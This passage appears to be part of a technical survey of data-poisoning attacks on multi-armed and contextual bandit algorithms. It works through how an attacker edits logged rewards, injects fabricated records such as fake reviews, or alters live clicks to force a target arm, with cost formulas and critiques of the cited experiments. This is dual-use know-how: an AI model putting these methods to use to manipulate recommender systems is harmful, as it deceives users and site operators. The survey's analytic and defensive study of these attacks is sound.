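For their main simulation, Ma and colleagues drew the parameter vectors of five arms and 1,000 logged contexts at random from the ten-dimensional unit vectors. The noise level was 0.1, and they chose the arm for each record at random, favouring arms with higher rewards. They then drew a new context, targeted the arm with the lowest index in that context, and solved the program for OFUL with λ = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.001. They repeated this 100 times with fresh data, and every attack succeeded.

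The feasibility theorem already implies that result. Each arm had around 200 records, and 200 random contexts span ten dimensions with certainty for all practical purposes. The cost of the attacks is more informative. Ma and colleagues measure it by the effort ratio

$$\frac{\|\Delta\|}{\|y\|} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_a\|\Delta_a\|^2}{\sum_a\|y_a\|^2}},$$

and its median over the 100 trials was 0.26. They read this as meaning that the attacker has to manipulate only about 26% of the rewards, which is a mistake. The figure compares the lengths of two vectors and does not count records. Changing each of 1,000 equal rewards by 26% gives a ratio of 0.26, and so does setting 68 of them to zero and leaving the other 932 alone.

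The attack changes far more than a quarter of the log. The squared cost is lower for many small changes than for a few large ones, so the optimal attack alters nearly every record of each arm it manipulates. In the example with indices from 0.097 to 0.959, it manipulated three of the five arms, and therefore roughly 600 of the 1,000 records. To raise the target arm in that example by changing only one record, an attacker would have to add about 14 to a reward, where clean rewards rarely exceed 1.

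A rough calculation gives a similar ratio. With 200 evenly spread contexts per arm, $\|p_a\|^2$ is about 0.045, and the squared reward changes for the three shifts in the example add up to about 9.5. The squares of the 1,000 clean rewards add up to about 110, so the effort ratio is about $\sqrt{9.5/110} \approx 0.29$. With ten times as many records, both sums would be about ten times larger and the ratio would hardly change. An attack with a ratio of 0.26 therefore falsifies the log fairly heavily for its size, even though each change is small enough to pass for noise, or nearly so.

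### Flipped clicks in Yahoo's log

Ma and colleagues also tested the attack on Yahoo's front-page data, where the reward was a click and therefore binary, unlike the simulated rewards, which could take any value. They chose a period of about three hours on 1 May 2009 during which the same 20 articles were available, and described each reader by six features. They used the first 8,000 visits as the log and 163,667 others as test data. (The period had 243,667 visits, which would leave 80,000 for the log, but the percentages they report fit 8,000.) They attacked three contexts in turn, each time choosing as the target the article with the lowest index in that context.

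Finding the smallest set of clicks to flip is a combinatorial problem. Ma and colleagues first let each falsified reward be any number between 0 and 1, which keeps the program convex. They then rounded the results to 0 or 1 using 10,000 different thresholds and kept the successful attack with the fewest flips. This method does not guarantee a minimum, so fewer flips might have been enough.

| Target context | Visits in the test data | Flipped rewards | Share of the log | Effort ratio | Test visits that get a different article |
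|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent | 5,508 | 82 | 1.0% | 0.572 | 53.9% |
| Middle | 106 | 9 | 0.1% | 0.189 | 7.5% |
| Least frequent | 1 | 19 | 0.2% | 0.275 | 50.4% |

All three attacks succeeded. Each time, the attacker only added clicks to the target article, on visits by readers similar to the chosen one, and left the other articles' records unchanged. Rounding is probably part of the reason. The best thresholds were 0.045, 0.191 and 0.044, so even a slight increase on a visit without a click could round up to a click, but a click on another article would disappear only if the program had cut it from 1 almost to 0.

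For the most frequent context, the effort ratio is higher than in the simulation, although the attacker changed only one record in a hundred. When all rewards are 0 or 1, the ratio is the square root of the number of flips divided by the number of clicks in the log. The three ratios all imply a log with about 251 clicks, a click rate of 3%. The 82 false clicks increase the total by a third, and all of them go to one article. If that article had an average share of the log, 400 visits, its recorded click rate would rise from a few percent to more than 20%. Even a crude check of click rates by article would reveal that. The nine false clicks for the middle context are much harder to spot.

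### Side effects on other users

The constraints apply to one context, but changing an arm's estimated vector changes its index in nearly all the others. Ma and colleagues measure this side effect as the share of contexts in which OFUL chooses a different arm after the attack. Multiplying a context by a positive number rescales all its indices equally without changing their order, so the affected contexts always form complete rays from the origin. The theory proves nothing more about the side effects, and their sizes come from experiments.

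With random contexts of two features and 2,000 records, the median side effect did not grow with the number of arms: it was 25%, 32% and 22% for three increasing numbers of arms. With five arms, the median fell sharply as the number of features grew, from 44% to 9% to 3.5%. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so changes designed for one context have little effect on most others. Ma and colleagues conclude that side effects will be a poor way to detect attacks in real applications with many features.

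Their Yahoo results weaken that conclusion. An attack aimed at a context that occurred once in the test data changed the article for more than 82,000 visits, half of the total. Even the most precise attack, on the middle context, changed about 12,000 visits to control 106. The simulated contexts point in all directions equally, but real readers resemble one another, so a false click from one reader raises the article's estimate for similar readers. The attacks on the most and least frequent contexts shared a target article and some flipped records, which fits their similar side effects. An attack's visibility may therefore depend more on how the site's readers cluster than on the number of features.

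Since only the target article's records changed in the Yahoo test, every visit that got a different article must have switched to or from it. A defender would probably notice an article that had rarely appeared taking up half the front-page slots. Ma and colleagues suggest using side effects for detection, and they leave open how an attacker might reduce them. They note that an attacker can target several contexts by repeating the constraints in their optimization program for each one. To limit side effects, an attacker could also add constraints that preserve OFUL's original choice in selected other contexts. These would be linear too, but they would require larger changes to the rewards and could make the attack impossible.

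### The same attack without contexts

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) adapts the method to algorithms that ignore contexts. For UCB, the program again minimises the sum of squared changes, and its constraints require the target arm's index in the next round to exceed every other index by a margin. This program always has a solution because the attacker can move the average reward of any arm with at least one trial to any value. UCB therefore has no counterpart to OFUL's protected contexts.

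Liu and Shroff also study two algorithms that choose partly at random. The first, ε-greedy, usually takes the arm with the best average but picks at random in a small and falling share of rounds. The attacker can give the target arm the best average but cannot control the random picks. The second, Thompson sampling, draws a plausible value for each arm at random and takes the arm with the highest. The exact constraint on the attack is hard to compute for Thompson sampling, so Liu and Shroff replace it with a stricter convex one. The resulting attacks succeed with high probability but may change the rewards more than necessary.

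The experiment had 1,000 trials with five arms, noise of 0.1 and a log of 1,000 rounds. The target arm had an expected reward of 0, and the others had expected rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. All the attacks succeeded, with effort ratios below 10% for ε-greedy, 5% for Thompson sampling and 2% for UCB.

These ratios are much lower than the 0.26 for OFUL, probably because the logs were collected differently. Ma and colleagues used a random rule that gave each arm around 200 records, while Liu and Shroff let the bandit algorithm collect the data, and a good algorithm rarely tries a bad arm. Suppose the best arm has an expected reward of 0.8 and UCB has tried the target arm twice. The target's index is then about 0.56 and the best arm's is about 0.83, so adding 0.27 to each of the target's two rewards makes the indices about equal. The effort ratio is about 1.5%.

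The method depends little on the details of the bandit problem, and later papers have adapted it. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019) edits stored rewards in reinforcement learning, where each choice also affects the situations that follow. Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah (2026), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-Dimensional Offline Bandits*, attack UCB by solving a similar quadratic program, but they alter the model that computes the rewards instead of the rewards themselves.

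An attack that inflates a few records may not last long, because the constraints guarantee the target arm's position only until the next update. In the two-trial example, if UCB updates after every round, a single true reward near 0 lowers the target's index to about 0.64, and UCB returns to the best arm. A site that updates overnight would show the target for a whole day before the update corrected the choice. An attacker who can edit the log only once, and wants the target arm chosen long afterwards, needs constraints that also cover the later rounds. Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, study that harder goal for an attacker who adds invented records to the log before the algorithm starts.

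## Adding fabricated records to the data

An attacker needs access to the database to edit stored rewards, but fake reviewers only need to open accounts and add their own reports. They can't change what genuine customers report. Zeng and colleagues model this as fake data injection. Each fabricated record consists of an arm and a reward, and the algorithm treats it like any other trial. The attacker can choose any arm, whereas someone who tampers with live rewards can only affect the arm the algorithm has just chosen. The reward must lie within the permitted range, from $r_{\min}$ to $r_{\max}$, and the system may limit how many records the attacker can add at a time.

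Attack cost is measured both as the number of fabricated records and as the total distance between the fabricated rewards and the true means of their arms. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total distance can't exceed the number of fabricated records.

### Burying the rivals

In simultaneous injection, the attacker waits until UCB has tried a rival arm i $N = \log T/\delta_0^2$ times and then adds n records with the lowest possible reward. By the exponential suppression lemma, UCB will leave the rival alone until the horizon if these records bring its average down to

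$$\ell = \hat\mu_{\text{target}} - 2\,b(N_{\text{target}}) - 3\sigma\delta_0 .$$

The rival's average becomes $(N\hat\mu_i + n\,r_{\min})/(N+n)$, which equals ℓ when

$$n = N\,\frac{\hat\mu_i-\ell}{\ell-r_{\min}} .$$

The attacker does this once for each rival and leaves the target's record alone.

For example, with a million rounds, ten arms, rewards between 0 and 1, σ = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and $\delta_0 = 0.2$, the attacker waits for 346 trials of the rival. If the rival's average is then 0.8, and the target has an average of 0.6 over 3,000 trials, ℓ is about 0.18 and the attacker needs about 1,200 fabricated rewards of zero. For a billion rounds, the waiting period and the number of zeros would both be only 1.5 times as large. With the other quantities fixed, both grow like log T, and so does the number of rounds in which UCB chooses an arm other than the target. A mixture of fabricated rewards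 with an average below ℓ also works and looks more natural, but it takes more records.

The attack has to push rivals below the target, so there must be room on the scale below the target's mean. Zeng and colleagues assume

$$r_{\min} < \mu_{\text{target}} - 3\,b(1) - 3\sigma\delta_0 .$$

This is a very strong assumption. With the values in the example, the lowest reward has to be 5.7 below the target's mean, which is impossible for clicks or any other rewards between 0 and 1. The gap is this large because the theorem uses a worst case, b(1), which is the margin for chance errors after a single trial. The proof also works with the margin that applies when the attacker injects the records. After 3,000 trials of the target, a target mean of 0.49 is enough.

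### Small batches

According to *Graph Learning for Fake Review Detection*, groups of fake reviewers tend to review the same products within a short period, and detectors search for such bursts. Zeng and colleagues therefore add a second method, periodic injection, for systems that accept at most f fabricated records per arm at a time and require a pause between batches. Each batch lowers the rival's average and also shrinks its exploration bonus, because UCB counts the fabricated records as trials. The attacker calculates how long UCB will avoid the rival and injects the next batch before that period ends. The theorem establishes the same bounds on attack cost for periodic injection as for simultaneous injection.

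The calculation only works if the first batch is big enough to put the rival below the target. In the example, ten zeros would lower the rival's average only from 0.80 to 0.78, and UCB would soon try it again. The attacker would need at least 234 zeros in the first batch to bring the average below the target's lower limit, and more to offset the bonus. On a short reward scale, periodic injection therefore needs a large first batch, which makes it much harder to hide than a series of small batches would be.

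Zeng and colleagues' main experiment used ten films from the MovieLens film ratings, with binary rewards generated from each film's mean rating and the least popular film as the target. Over a million rounds, UCB chose the target 99.68% of the time under both methods. It tried each of the other nine films 346 times, which accounts for nearly all the remaining rounds. As a control, they injected the same number of fabricated records for each film at random times, and UCB chose the target only 0.02% of the time. By the middle of such a run, the best film has so many genuine ratings that a batch of fabricated low ones hardly moves its average.

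The batch size in this experiment was ten, and every periodic schedule passed the attackers' feasibility test. Adding ten zeros to 346 genuine ratings could not have passed it, which suggests that the fabricated rewards were several points below zero, while the genuine ones were 0 or 1. An experiment with Thompson sampling also suggests fabricated rewards below zero. The target's share was 99.99%, with an average of fewer than 18 fabricated records across nine rivals, or fewer than two per rival. Each rival had 14 genuine trials by then, so two zeros would have lowered its average by only an eighth. The experiments support the argument about timing, but they are weak evidence about an attacker who can't post a rating below one star.

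Zeng and colleagues extend the idea to any algorithm that tries an arm at most B more times while its average stays below the best arm's, such as UCB, Thompson sampling and ε-greedy. The attacker can't prevent ε-greedy's random picks, but can add enough low-reward records in advance to outweigh B high rewards. The number of fabricated records grows sublinearly if B does.

### When all the records come before launch

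Sellers who buy fake reviews mostly buy praise for their own products rather than try to suppress rivals. In October 2026, Zeng, Poon and colleagues set out to explain when buying praise makes sense. Their attacker adds records to the log of a warm-started algorithm before the algorithm goes live and can do nothing afterwards. The genuine part of the log is small, with a fixed number of records per arm. The horizon T counts genuine records, fabricated records and live rounds. Attack cost is the number of fabricated records.

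Suppose the target's true mean is $r_{\min}$, the lowest possible reward. The attacker can then only lower the rivals' averages to about the same value, and UCB favours whichever arm has the fewest trials. UCB would stay on the target for the whole horizon only if each rival had roughly as many records as the target eventually gets, so the number of fabricated records would be proportional to $T$. To avoid this, the attacker has to raise the target's average above $r_{\min}$.

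That lift wears off. If the attacker gives the target $n_K$ records with the highest reward, and UCB then chooses it in about T live rounds, the genuine rewards pull its average down to roughly

$$r_{\min} + R\,\frac{n_K}{T},$$

where $R = r_{\max}-r_{\min}$ and $n_K$ is small compared with T. To keep the average at a height ρ above the floor until the end, the attacker needs about $T\rho/R$ perfect records.

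Fabricated low rewards for a rival arm keep their effect because UCB never chooses that arm, so no real rewards dilute them. The arm's average stays fixed, and its exploration bonus grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{\log t}$. If the average is at the floor, the arm's upper confidence bound stays within $\rho$ of the floor until the horizon $T$ when $3\sigma\sqrt{\log T/N_i}\le\rho$, where $N_i$ is the number of records for the arm. This requires at least $9\sigma^2\log T/\rho^2$ records.

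### Two records for the target, one against the rivals

For K arms, the total number of fabricated records is therefore about

$$\frac{T\rho}{R} + \frac{9\sigma^2(K-1)\log T}{\rho^2}.$$

The first term is praise for the target and the second is abuse of the rivals. A greater height ρ makes praise more expensive and abuse cheaper. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\rho^* = \left(\frac{18\,\sigma^2R\,(K-1)\log T}{T}\right)^{1/3}.$$

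At this height the first term is exactly twice the second. Raising ρ by 1% adds 1% to the praise and saves about 2% of the abuse, so the two effects cancel when there is twice as much praise. Substituting ρ* into the sum gives the minimum cost to leading order:

$$\Lambda_T = \frac32\left(\frac{18\,\sigma^2(K-1)\,T^2\log T}{R^2}\right)^{1/3},$$

which is of order $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$.

Zeng, Poon and colleagues prove that no other attack does substantially better in this situation. Any attack that makes UCB choose the target in every live round must satisfy both constraints, and eliminating ρ from them gives a lower bound on the product of $n_K^2$ and the number of records against rivals. For a fixed product, the sum of $n_K$ and the number of records against rivals is smallest when $n_K$ is twice as large. An attacker who adds close to the minimum number of records must therefore use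 about two thirds of them on the target. The result holds when the target's mean is much closer to the floor than ρ*.

With σ = 0.5, K = 10, R = 1 and T = 1,000,000, the formula gives ρ* ≈ 0.082, and the attack requires about 124,000 fabricated records. About 82,000 of them give the target high rewards, and each of the nine rivals gets about 4,600 records with low rewards. Although the attack is sublinear, the number of fabricated records equals 12% of the horizon. This share falls only in inverse proportion to the cube root of $T/\log T$, so it is still 1.4% at a billion rounds and reaches 1% at about three billion.

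The attack needs far fewer fabricated records when the target is better. If the target's mean is a distance h above the floor, and h is well above ρ*, the attacker hardly needs to make it look better, and the number of records is of order $K\log T/h^2$. For h = 0.5, about 1,100 records would do in the same example. But the attacker has to be sure of h in advance, and the construction estimates it from the genuine log and subtracts a safety margin of 2b(N). With five genuine records per arm, that margin is 1.97, which is wider than the whole scale. The attacker must then assume the worst and add 124,000 records even if the target is quite good, unless better information comes from elsewhere.

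The best division depends on how the algorithm explores:

| Algorithm | Bad records per rival for height ρ | Order of the cost | Cost for T = 1,000,000, K = 10 | Target's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | proportional to $\log T/\rho^2$ | $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$ | 124,000 | 2/3 |
| Thompson sampling | proportional to $\log T/\rho^2$ | $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$ | 161,000 | 2/3 |
| ε-greedy | $RB/\rho$ | $\sqrt{TK\log T}$ | 31,000 | 1/2 |

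The table's figures are calculated from the formulas of Zeng, Poon and colleagues with R = 1 and δ = 0.05. The ε-greedy figure applies when the algorithm picks at random with probability min(1, K/s) in round s and the log contains only fabricated records. Adding more records can't prevent these random picks, but it can outweigh the rewards they produce. The split is equal because the number of records needed scales as 1/ρ instead of 1/ρ². Zeng, Poon and colleagues prove for UCB alone that a near-optimal attack must use the stated split. For the other two algorithms, the table describes an attack that works.

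### The film *Glitter*

Zeng, Poon and colleagues tested the attack on a larger MovieLens collection, counting ratings of four stars or more as 1 and the rest as 0. The target was *Glitter*, with 11 positive ratings out of 669, a mean of 0.016. The rivals were the most-rated other films, and each film started with five genuine records. UCB chose *Glitter* in every live round of every run, for all the horizons and numbers of films they tried. As T grew, the attack's cost approached $\Lambda_T$ and the target's share approached two thirds.

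For comparison, they ran an attack that waits for UCB to choose a rival and then sets the reward to zero. After a million rounds, UCB had still chosen rivals nearly half the time. This is expected from the UCB index, because *Glitter*'s average is only 0.016 above zero and each rival needs about 53,000 trials before its bonus is small enough for UCB to prefer *Glitter*. Nine rivals use up some 480,000 rounds, and the attacker must alter the reward in every one. An earlier attack by Xu and colleagues, which doesn't observe the algorithm's choices, has an attack cost of order $K\log T/h^2$ and becomes useless as $h$ approaches zero.

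The simulated attack would be easy to notice in practice. With ten films and a horizon of a million rounds, the log contains 50 genuine records and about 124,000 fabricated ones. When the algorithm is deployed, *Glitter* would already have more than 80,000 perfect ratings, over a hundred times the number of real ratings it has in the collection.

Zeng, Poon and colleagues acknowledge that their learner trusts everything in the log and that their theorems assume the clean log is small. A larger clean log would make averages harder to shift, but it would also reduce the rival arms' bonuses, which helps the attacker. They leave open which effect is stronger.

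A learner can also use an old log without trusting it fully. *Online Bandits with (Biased) Offline Data* (2024) presents MIN-UCB, a variant of UCB for logs whose rewards may follow a different distribution from the live ones. It needs a limit on the difference as an extra input, because the limit can't be determined from the log alone. For *Glitter*, a correct limit would have to be close to 1, so the log would provide almost no evidence about the film.

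### No counterpart for OFUL

All these theorems concern UCB, Thompson sampling and ε-greedy without contexts. Nobody appears to have published an injection attack on OFUL with a comparable guarantee, and Zeng and colleagues list contextual bandits as an open problem. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) surveys attacks on linear contextual bandits that change rewards, contexts and actions, but mentions none that add fabricated records. The nearest work is on defences. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Linear Bandits* (2022), Jadbabaie, Li and colleagues let many agents learn one linear model together while fewer than half of them behave arbitrarily, and keep regret to order $T^{3/4}$ up to logarithmic factors. *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) studies logs that are biased in some directions of the feature space, but not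 an attacker who chooses those directions.

OFUL may well be more exposed to fabricated records than to edited rewards. Some contexts are safe from the attack of Ma and colleagues because edited rewards don't affect the exploration bonuses. But the attacker chooses the context of a fabricated record, and that context enters the matrix V and so affects the bonuses. If the log contains no readers who like politics, the attacker can invent some. With enough of them, he can both raise the target's estimate for such readers and shrink the rivals' bonuses.

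The amount of fabricated data needed is harder to guess. When arms are coordinate vectors, OFUL behaves much like UCB, so a similar balance between fabricated high rewards for the target and low rewards for its rivals should apply. When arms share features, high rewards for the target also raise the estimates of rivals that resemble it, and genuine rewards from the target keep correcting those estimates after launch.

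## Changing rewards while the algorithm runs

An attacker who sits between the users and a running algorithm sees each choice and can change the reward before the algorithm receives it. Most attacks of this kind rely on the same argument, which uses the algorithm's own regret guarantee to show that the attack works.

### Low regret makes an attack cheap

Suppose the attacker lowers the reward of every non-target arm, whenever the algorithm chooses it, so that its expected value is at least Δ below the target arm's. The algorithm then faces an ordinary bandit problem in which the target arm is best. Each choice of another arm adds at least Δ to the regret in this altered problem. If the algorithm guarantees a regret of at most $R_T$ there, it can choose non-target arms in at most $R_T/\Delta$ rounds. The attacker changes rewards only in those rounds, so if no single change exceeds B,

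$$\text{attack cost} \le \frac{B\,R_T}{\Delta}.$$

The sooner an algorithm stops choosing arms that look bad, the less the attacker has to change the rewards in total. Suppose there are two arms, σ = 0.1 and a million rounds, and the rival's expected reward is 0.5 above the target's. The attacker subtracts 0.6 from every reward of the rival, which puts it 0.1 below the target. UCB tries the rival until its bonus $3\sigma\sqrt{\log T/N}$ falls to 0.1, which takes about 124 trials, so the attacker subtracts about 75 in total. An algorithm that picked arms at random would try the rival about 500,000 times. The attacker would have to subtract about 300,000 in total, and this would not change how often the algorithm picked the target.

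The altered problem differs from the real one in every round, because the rival's reward would also have been lower in the rounds when the algorithm chose the target. The attacker doesn't have to make those changes, because nobody sees the rival's reward in those rounds. The argument therefore needs an attacker who acts after the algorithm chooses, or who can predict its choice, which is possible with UCB and OFUL.

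It also needs a limit on the change in a single round, since otherwise a few rounds could add up to a large total change. The regret guarantee must also cover the altered problem. For UCB, this means that each arm's falsified rewards have a fixed mean and noise no larger than σ allows. For OFUL in the shared-parameter model, the lowered rewards must also fit a single linear model, and in some problems no such model makes the target arm best without changing that arm's own rewards.

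Jun and colleagues use the argument for what they call the oracle attack, in which the attacker knows the true expected rewards and lowers each rival's reward by its lead over the target plus a small margin. If rewards are clicks, the attacker can get the same effect by deleting some of them at random. An article with a click rate of 60% will look worse than a target with 50% if the attacker deletes each of its clicks with a probability of one third, which lowers its rate to 40%. An attacker who doesn't know the leads could subtract the same guessed amount from every rival's reward, but this works only if the guess exceeds the largest lead, and a guess that is far too high makes every change larger than necessary.

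### Estimating the true rewards

The attack that Jun and colleagues designed for UCB replaces the guess with the data. The attacker has to know σ but not the expected rewards. UCB first tries every arm once without interference. From then on, whenever it chooses a rival i, the attacker subtracts the smallest amount that achieves

$$\hat\mu_i \le \hat\mu_{\text{target}} - 2\,b(N_{\text{target}}) - \Delta_0 .$$

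Here $\hat\mu_i$ is the average of the rewards UCB has received from the arm, including the falsified ones, b(N) is the margin for chance errors that also appears in the exponential suppression lemma, and $\Delta_0 > 0$ is a number the attacker picks. The attacker changes nothing if the average is already low enough, and never changes the target's rewards.

UCB returns to the rival only when the bonus $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t/N_i}$ has grown to at least $\Delta_0$. With probability at least 1 − δ, each rival therefore gets no more than

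$$2 + \frac{9\sigma^2}{\Delta_0^2}\log T$$

trials. If $g_i$ is the rival's true lead over the target, or zero if it has none, the attacker subtracts at most $g_i + \Delta_0 + 4b(N_i)$ per trial on average. For $\Delta_0$ of about σ, the total cost is of order log T, as it is for the oracle attack.

In a simulation with two arms and ten million rounds, UCB chose the worse arm in all but two rounds under attack, and only 156 times without the attack. Most of the total change to the rewards came at the beginning. The margin 2b is widest when the target arm has been tried only a few times, so the first change lowers the better arm's average so much that UCB avoids that arm for a long time.

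A similar rule without $\Delta_0$ works against ε-greedy. It gives the target arm the highest average reward, so the algorithm chooses the target whenever it isn't picking at random. If the probability of a random pick falls in proportion to 1/t, there are about log T random picks, and the total change to the rewards is again of order log T. In a simulation of 10,000 rounds, ε-greedy chose the target 9,994 times, compared with 6 without the attack.

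The rule for UCB assumes that the attacker can subtract any amount, so it doesn't work for clicks, which can only be 0 or 1. With two arms, σ = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and $\Delta_0 = 0.5$, the margin 2b(1) is about 3.1. If the target's average after one trial is 0.5, the attacker would have to report a reward of about −7 for the rival's second trial. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that bounded or discrete rewards need a new analysis. The attacker could wait until the target has thousands of trials and the margin is small, as Zeng and colleagues do with fabricated records, but UCB would choose other arms in more rounds in the meantime.

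### An attacker who doesn't know the algorithm

A rule built on UCB's index is of little use to someone who doesn't know what algorithm a site runs. The online attack of Liu and Shroff, called ACE (adaptive attack by constant estimation), needs no such knowledge. The attacker keeps a separate record of the genuine rewards and, when the algorithm chooses arm i, subtracts an upper estimate of its lead,

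$$\max\left\{0,\ \hat\mu^0_i - \hat\mu^0_{\text{target}} + b(N_i) + b(N_{\text{target}})\right\},$$

where $\hat\mu^0$ is an average of genuine rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is never below the true lead, so the falsified rewards of the rivals are on average no better than the target's. According to their theorem, ACE makes any algorithm with logarithmic regret choose the target in all but o(T) rounds, at a cost of order

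$$\log T\sum_{i}\big(g_i + 4\,b(1)\big).$$

Liu and Shroff conclude that no good bandit algorithm can withstand an attacker of this kind.

The conclusion holds for attackers who know the expected rewards, because the oracle attack establishes it, but the theorem about ACE is less certain. ACE subtracts less as the estimates improve, so the mean of the rival arms' falsified rewards changes over time. Garcelon and colleagues point out that an algorithm with low regret in a stationary problem may not have low regret when the problem changes over time.

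The shrinking margin causes a second difficulty. A rival's falsified rewards are below the target's by about $b(N_i) + b(N_{\text{target}})$, which tends to zero as trials accumulate, while the general argument divides by a fixed Δ. A rough calculation for UCB shows the effect. After N trials, the average of the rival's falsified rewards is about 2b(N) below the target's mean, because the earlier subtractions were larger. UCB keeps returning to the arm as long as its bonus exceeds that difference, which means as long as

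$$3\sqrt{\log t} > 2\sqrt{2\log\frac{\pi^2KN^2}{3\delta}} .$$

Solving for N gives a number of trials that grows like $T^{9/16}$, slightly faster than √T. The attack would still succeed at sublinear cost, but not at logarithmic cost. An attacker can keep the cost logarithmic by subtracting a further fixed amount each time.

The simulations are consistent with this, but they are too short to be conclusive. Over 100,000 rounds with two arms, ACE changed the rewards by slightly more in total than Jun and colleagues' attack did when the target was ε-greedy, and by much more when it was UCB.

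### One large change or many small ones

Jun and colleagues noticed that an attacker who knows the horizon can do much better than log T. Suppose UCB has recorded N trials of a rival. To keep the arm out until round T, its average has to be $3\sigma\sqrt{\log T/N}$ below the target's. The attacker must have subtracted that amount and the rival's true lead N times over, so the total is about

$$N g_i + 3\sigma\sqrt{N\log T}.$$

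Both terms increase with N, so the attacker changes the rewards least in total by acting at the first opportunity and using a large margin. In the example with σ = 0.1, a lead of 0.5 and a million rounds, a margin of 0.1 requires 124 trials and a total change of about 75. A margin of 1.1 requires one trial and a change of 1.6. With N fixed, only the second term depends on the horizon, and it grows with √log T. With a fixed margin, N grows with log T, and the attacker must offset the rival's true lead in every trial.

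Jun and colleagues left open whether the lower cost is possible for an attacker who doesn't know T and so can't calculate how large the single change has to be. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, which extends the earlier paper on UCB, shows that it is. The attacker raises the margin exponentially with each trial:

$$\hat\mu_i \le \hat\mu_{\text{target}} - 2\,b(N_{\text{target}}) - 3\sigma e^{N_i}.$$

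If $N_i$ counts the current trial, UCB returns to the arm after its first trial when $\log t$ reaches $e^2$, at about round 1,600. After the second trial, it returns when $\log t$ reaches $2e^4$, at about round $10^{47}$. The number of trials grows like $\log\log T$. For each rival, the total attack cost is of order $\sqrt{\log T}$, up to $\log\log$ factors, plus the rival's lead. In the running example, the attack cost for the two trials is about 5.5, which is more than 1.6, but two trials are enough for any practical horizon.

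Zuo also proves that no attack can do substantially better. The theorem concerns two arms with normally distributed rewards, the better of which leads by g, and a sufficiently long horizon. If the attacker spends less than

$$g + 0.22\,\sigma\sqrt{\log T} - 1,$$

then with probability 0.9 UCB chooses the better arm in more than T/26 rounds. This holds even for an attacker who knows T. The constants make the bound empty for small σ at ordinary horizons (in the running example it is negative), so its value lies in the growth rate. The reasoning is the cost calculation in reverse. UCB can choose the target late in the horizon only if the better arm's index is lower at that point, and the attacker must have paid for the difference.

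The result for Thompson sampling is similar, with an attack and a lower bound of order √log T. For ε-greedy, the lower bound is of order log T, so the attack of Jun and colleagues changes the rewards by about as little as possible in total. The algorithm's random picks produce about log T genuine rewards for the better arm, and the attacker has to offset each one. UCB wastes the fewest rounds on arms with bad records, so attacking it takes less total change to the rewards than attacking an algorithm that checks those arms at random. In the earlier version of the paper, Zuo suggests that UCB may be the easiest of the popular algorithms to exploit.

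The attacker loses this advantage if rewards have a lowest value. An article whose click rate appears to be zero is still only 0.5 below a target with a click rate of 50%. As with fabricated records, UCB then stops choosing the article until the horizon only after trying it a number of times that grows with log T. In a system that learns from clicks, the total change to the rewards must therefore again be of order log T, whatever the attacker's strategy.

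### Attacking without seeing the choices

All these attackers react to what the algorithm does. *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy, 2021) studies a weak adversary, who sets the false rewards of all arms before the algorithm chooses and never learns which arm it chose. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The attack cost is the number of rounds in which the attacker changes at least one arm's reward, whether or not the algorithm chooses that arm. The oracle attack on a randomised algorithm would have an attack cost of T, because the attacker would have to prepare false rewards in every round.

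Their attack is over soon after the start:

1. For the first $C_1$ rounds, every arm's reward is 0. All arms look equally bad, so the algorithm spreads its trials evenly and each rival builds up a long record of zeros.
2. For the next $C_2$ rounds, the target's reward is 1 and all others are 0. This repairs the target's average until it is about as high as its true mean.
3. After that, the attacker does nothing.

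If the attacker replaces every arm's reward with zero, including the target's, the algorithm tries the other arms often enough to shrink their exploration bonuses permanently. If the attacker leaves the target's rewards alone, the target becomes attractive immediately and the algorithm rarely tries the other arms. Their bonuses then stay large, and the attacker has to keep intervening.

The version of UCB in this paper has the bonus $\sqrt{\log T/N}$. A rival arm whose N rewards are all zero has an index below the target's true mean μ when N exceeds $\log T/\mu^2$. The first phase must give each of the K arms that many zeros, so the attack needs order $K\log T/\mu^2$ rounds. In a simulation with means of 0.9 and 0.8 and 50,000 rounds, Xu and colleagues used 34 rounds for the first phase and 66 for the second. Each arm gets about 17 zeros in the first phase, which leaves the better arm with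 an index of 0.798, just under the target's mean. UCB hardly ever chose the better arm again, although only 0.2% of the rounds were corrupted.

The attacker needs to know the target's mean to set the length of the phases. In a second version, the attacker estimates this mean from genuine rewards during the first phase, and the amount of corruption required is of the same order.

More generally, Xu and colleagues consider algorithms that use only the average reward and number of trials of each arm, such as UCB, Thompson sampling and ε-greedy. They prove that if such an algorithm has sublinear regret on clean data, there is some problem in which corrupting o(T) rounds makes its regret proportional to T. They note that EXP3, a randomised algorithm outside this class with a regret guarantee for arbitrary sequences of rewards, withstands these attacks. Changing all the rewards in o(T) rounds alters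 the total reward of any arm by only o(T), so low regret on the falsified rewards implies low regret on the genuine ones.

To overwrite all the feedback in the first rounds, an attacker needs a lot of control for a short time, which a group of coordinated early users of a new service might have. In *Observation-Free Attacks on Online Learning to Rank*, Chattopadhyay, Karamchandani and Moharir (2025) adapt the method to two UCB-type algorithms that learn from clicks how to rank items, and prove that on the order of log T false responses are enough. With ten films and 500,000 rounds, their attacks used about 11,000 and 13,000 rounds, less than 3% of the total.

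### Rewards that depend on the context

When rewards depend on context, the target arm has to look best in every context. Garcelon and colleagues show how to achieve this for the separate-parameter model. They assume that contexts are drawn at random and have length at most L, and that expected rewards lie between 0 and 1. The attacker sees the context, the chosen arm and its reward, and wants the algorithm to choose from a set of target arms in all but o(T) rounds.

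In their main attack, the attacker replaces the reward with zero-mean random noise whenever the algorithm chooses a non-target arm, and otherwise changes nothing. The attacker needs to know how noisy the rewards normally are, but doesn't have to estimate anything.

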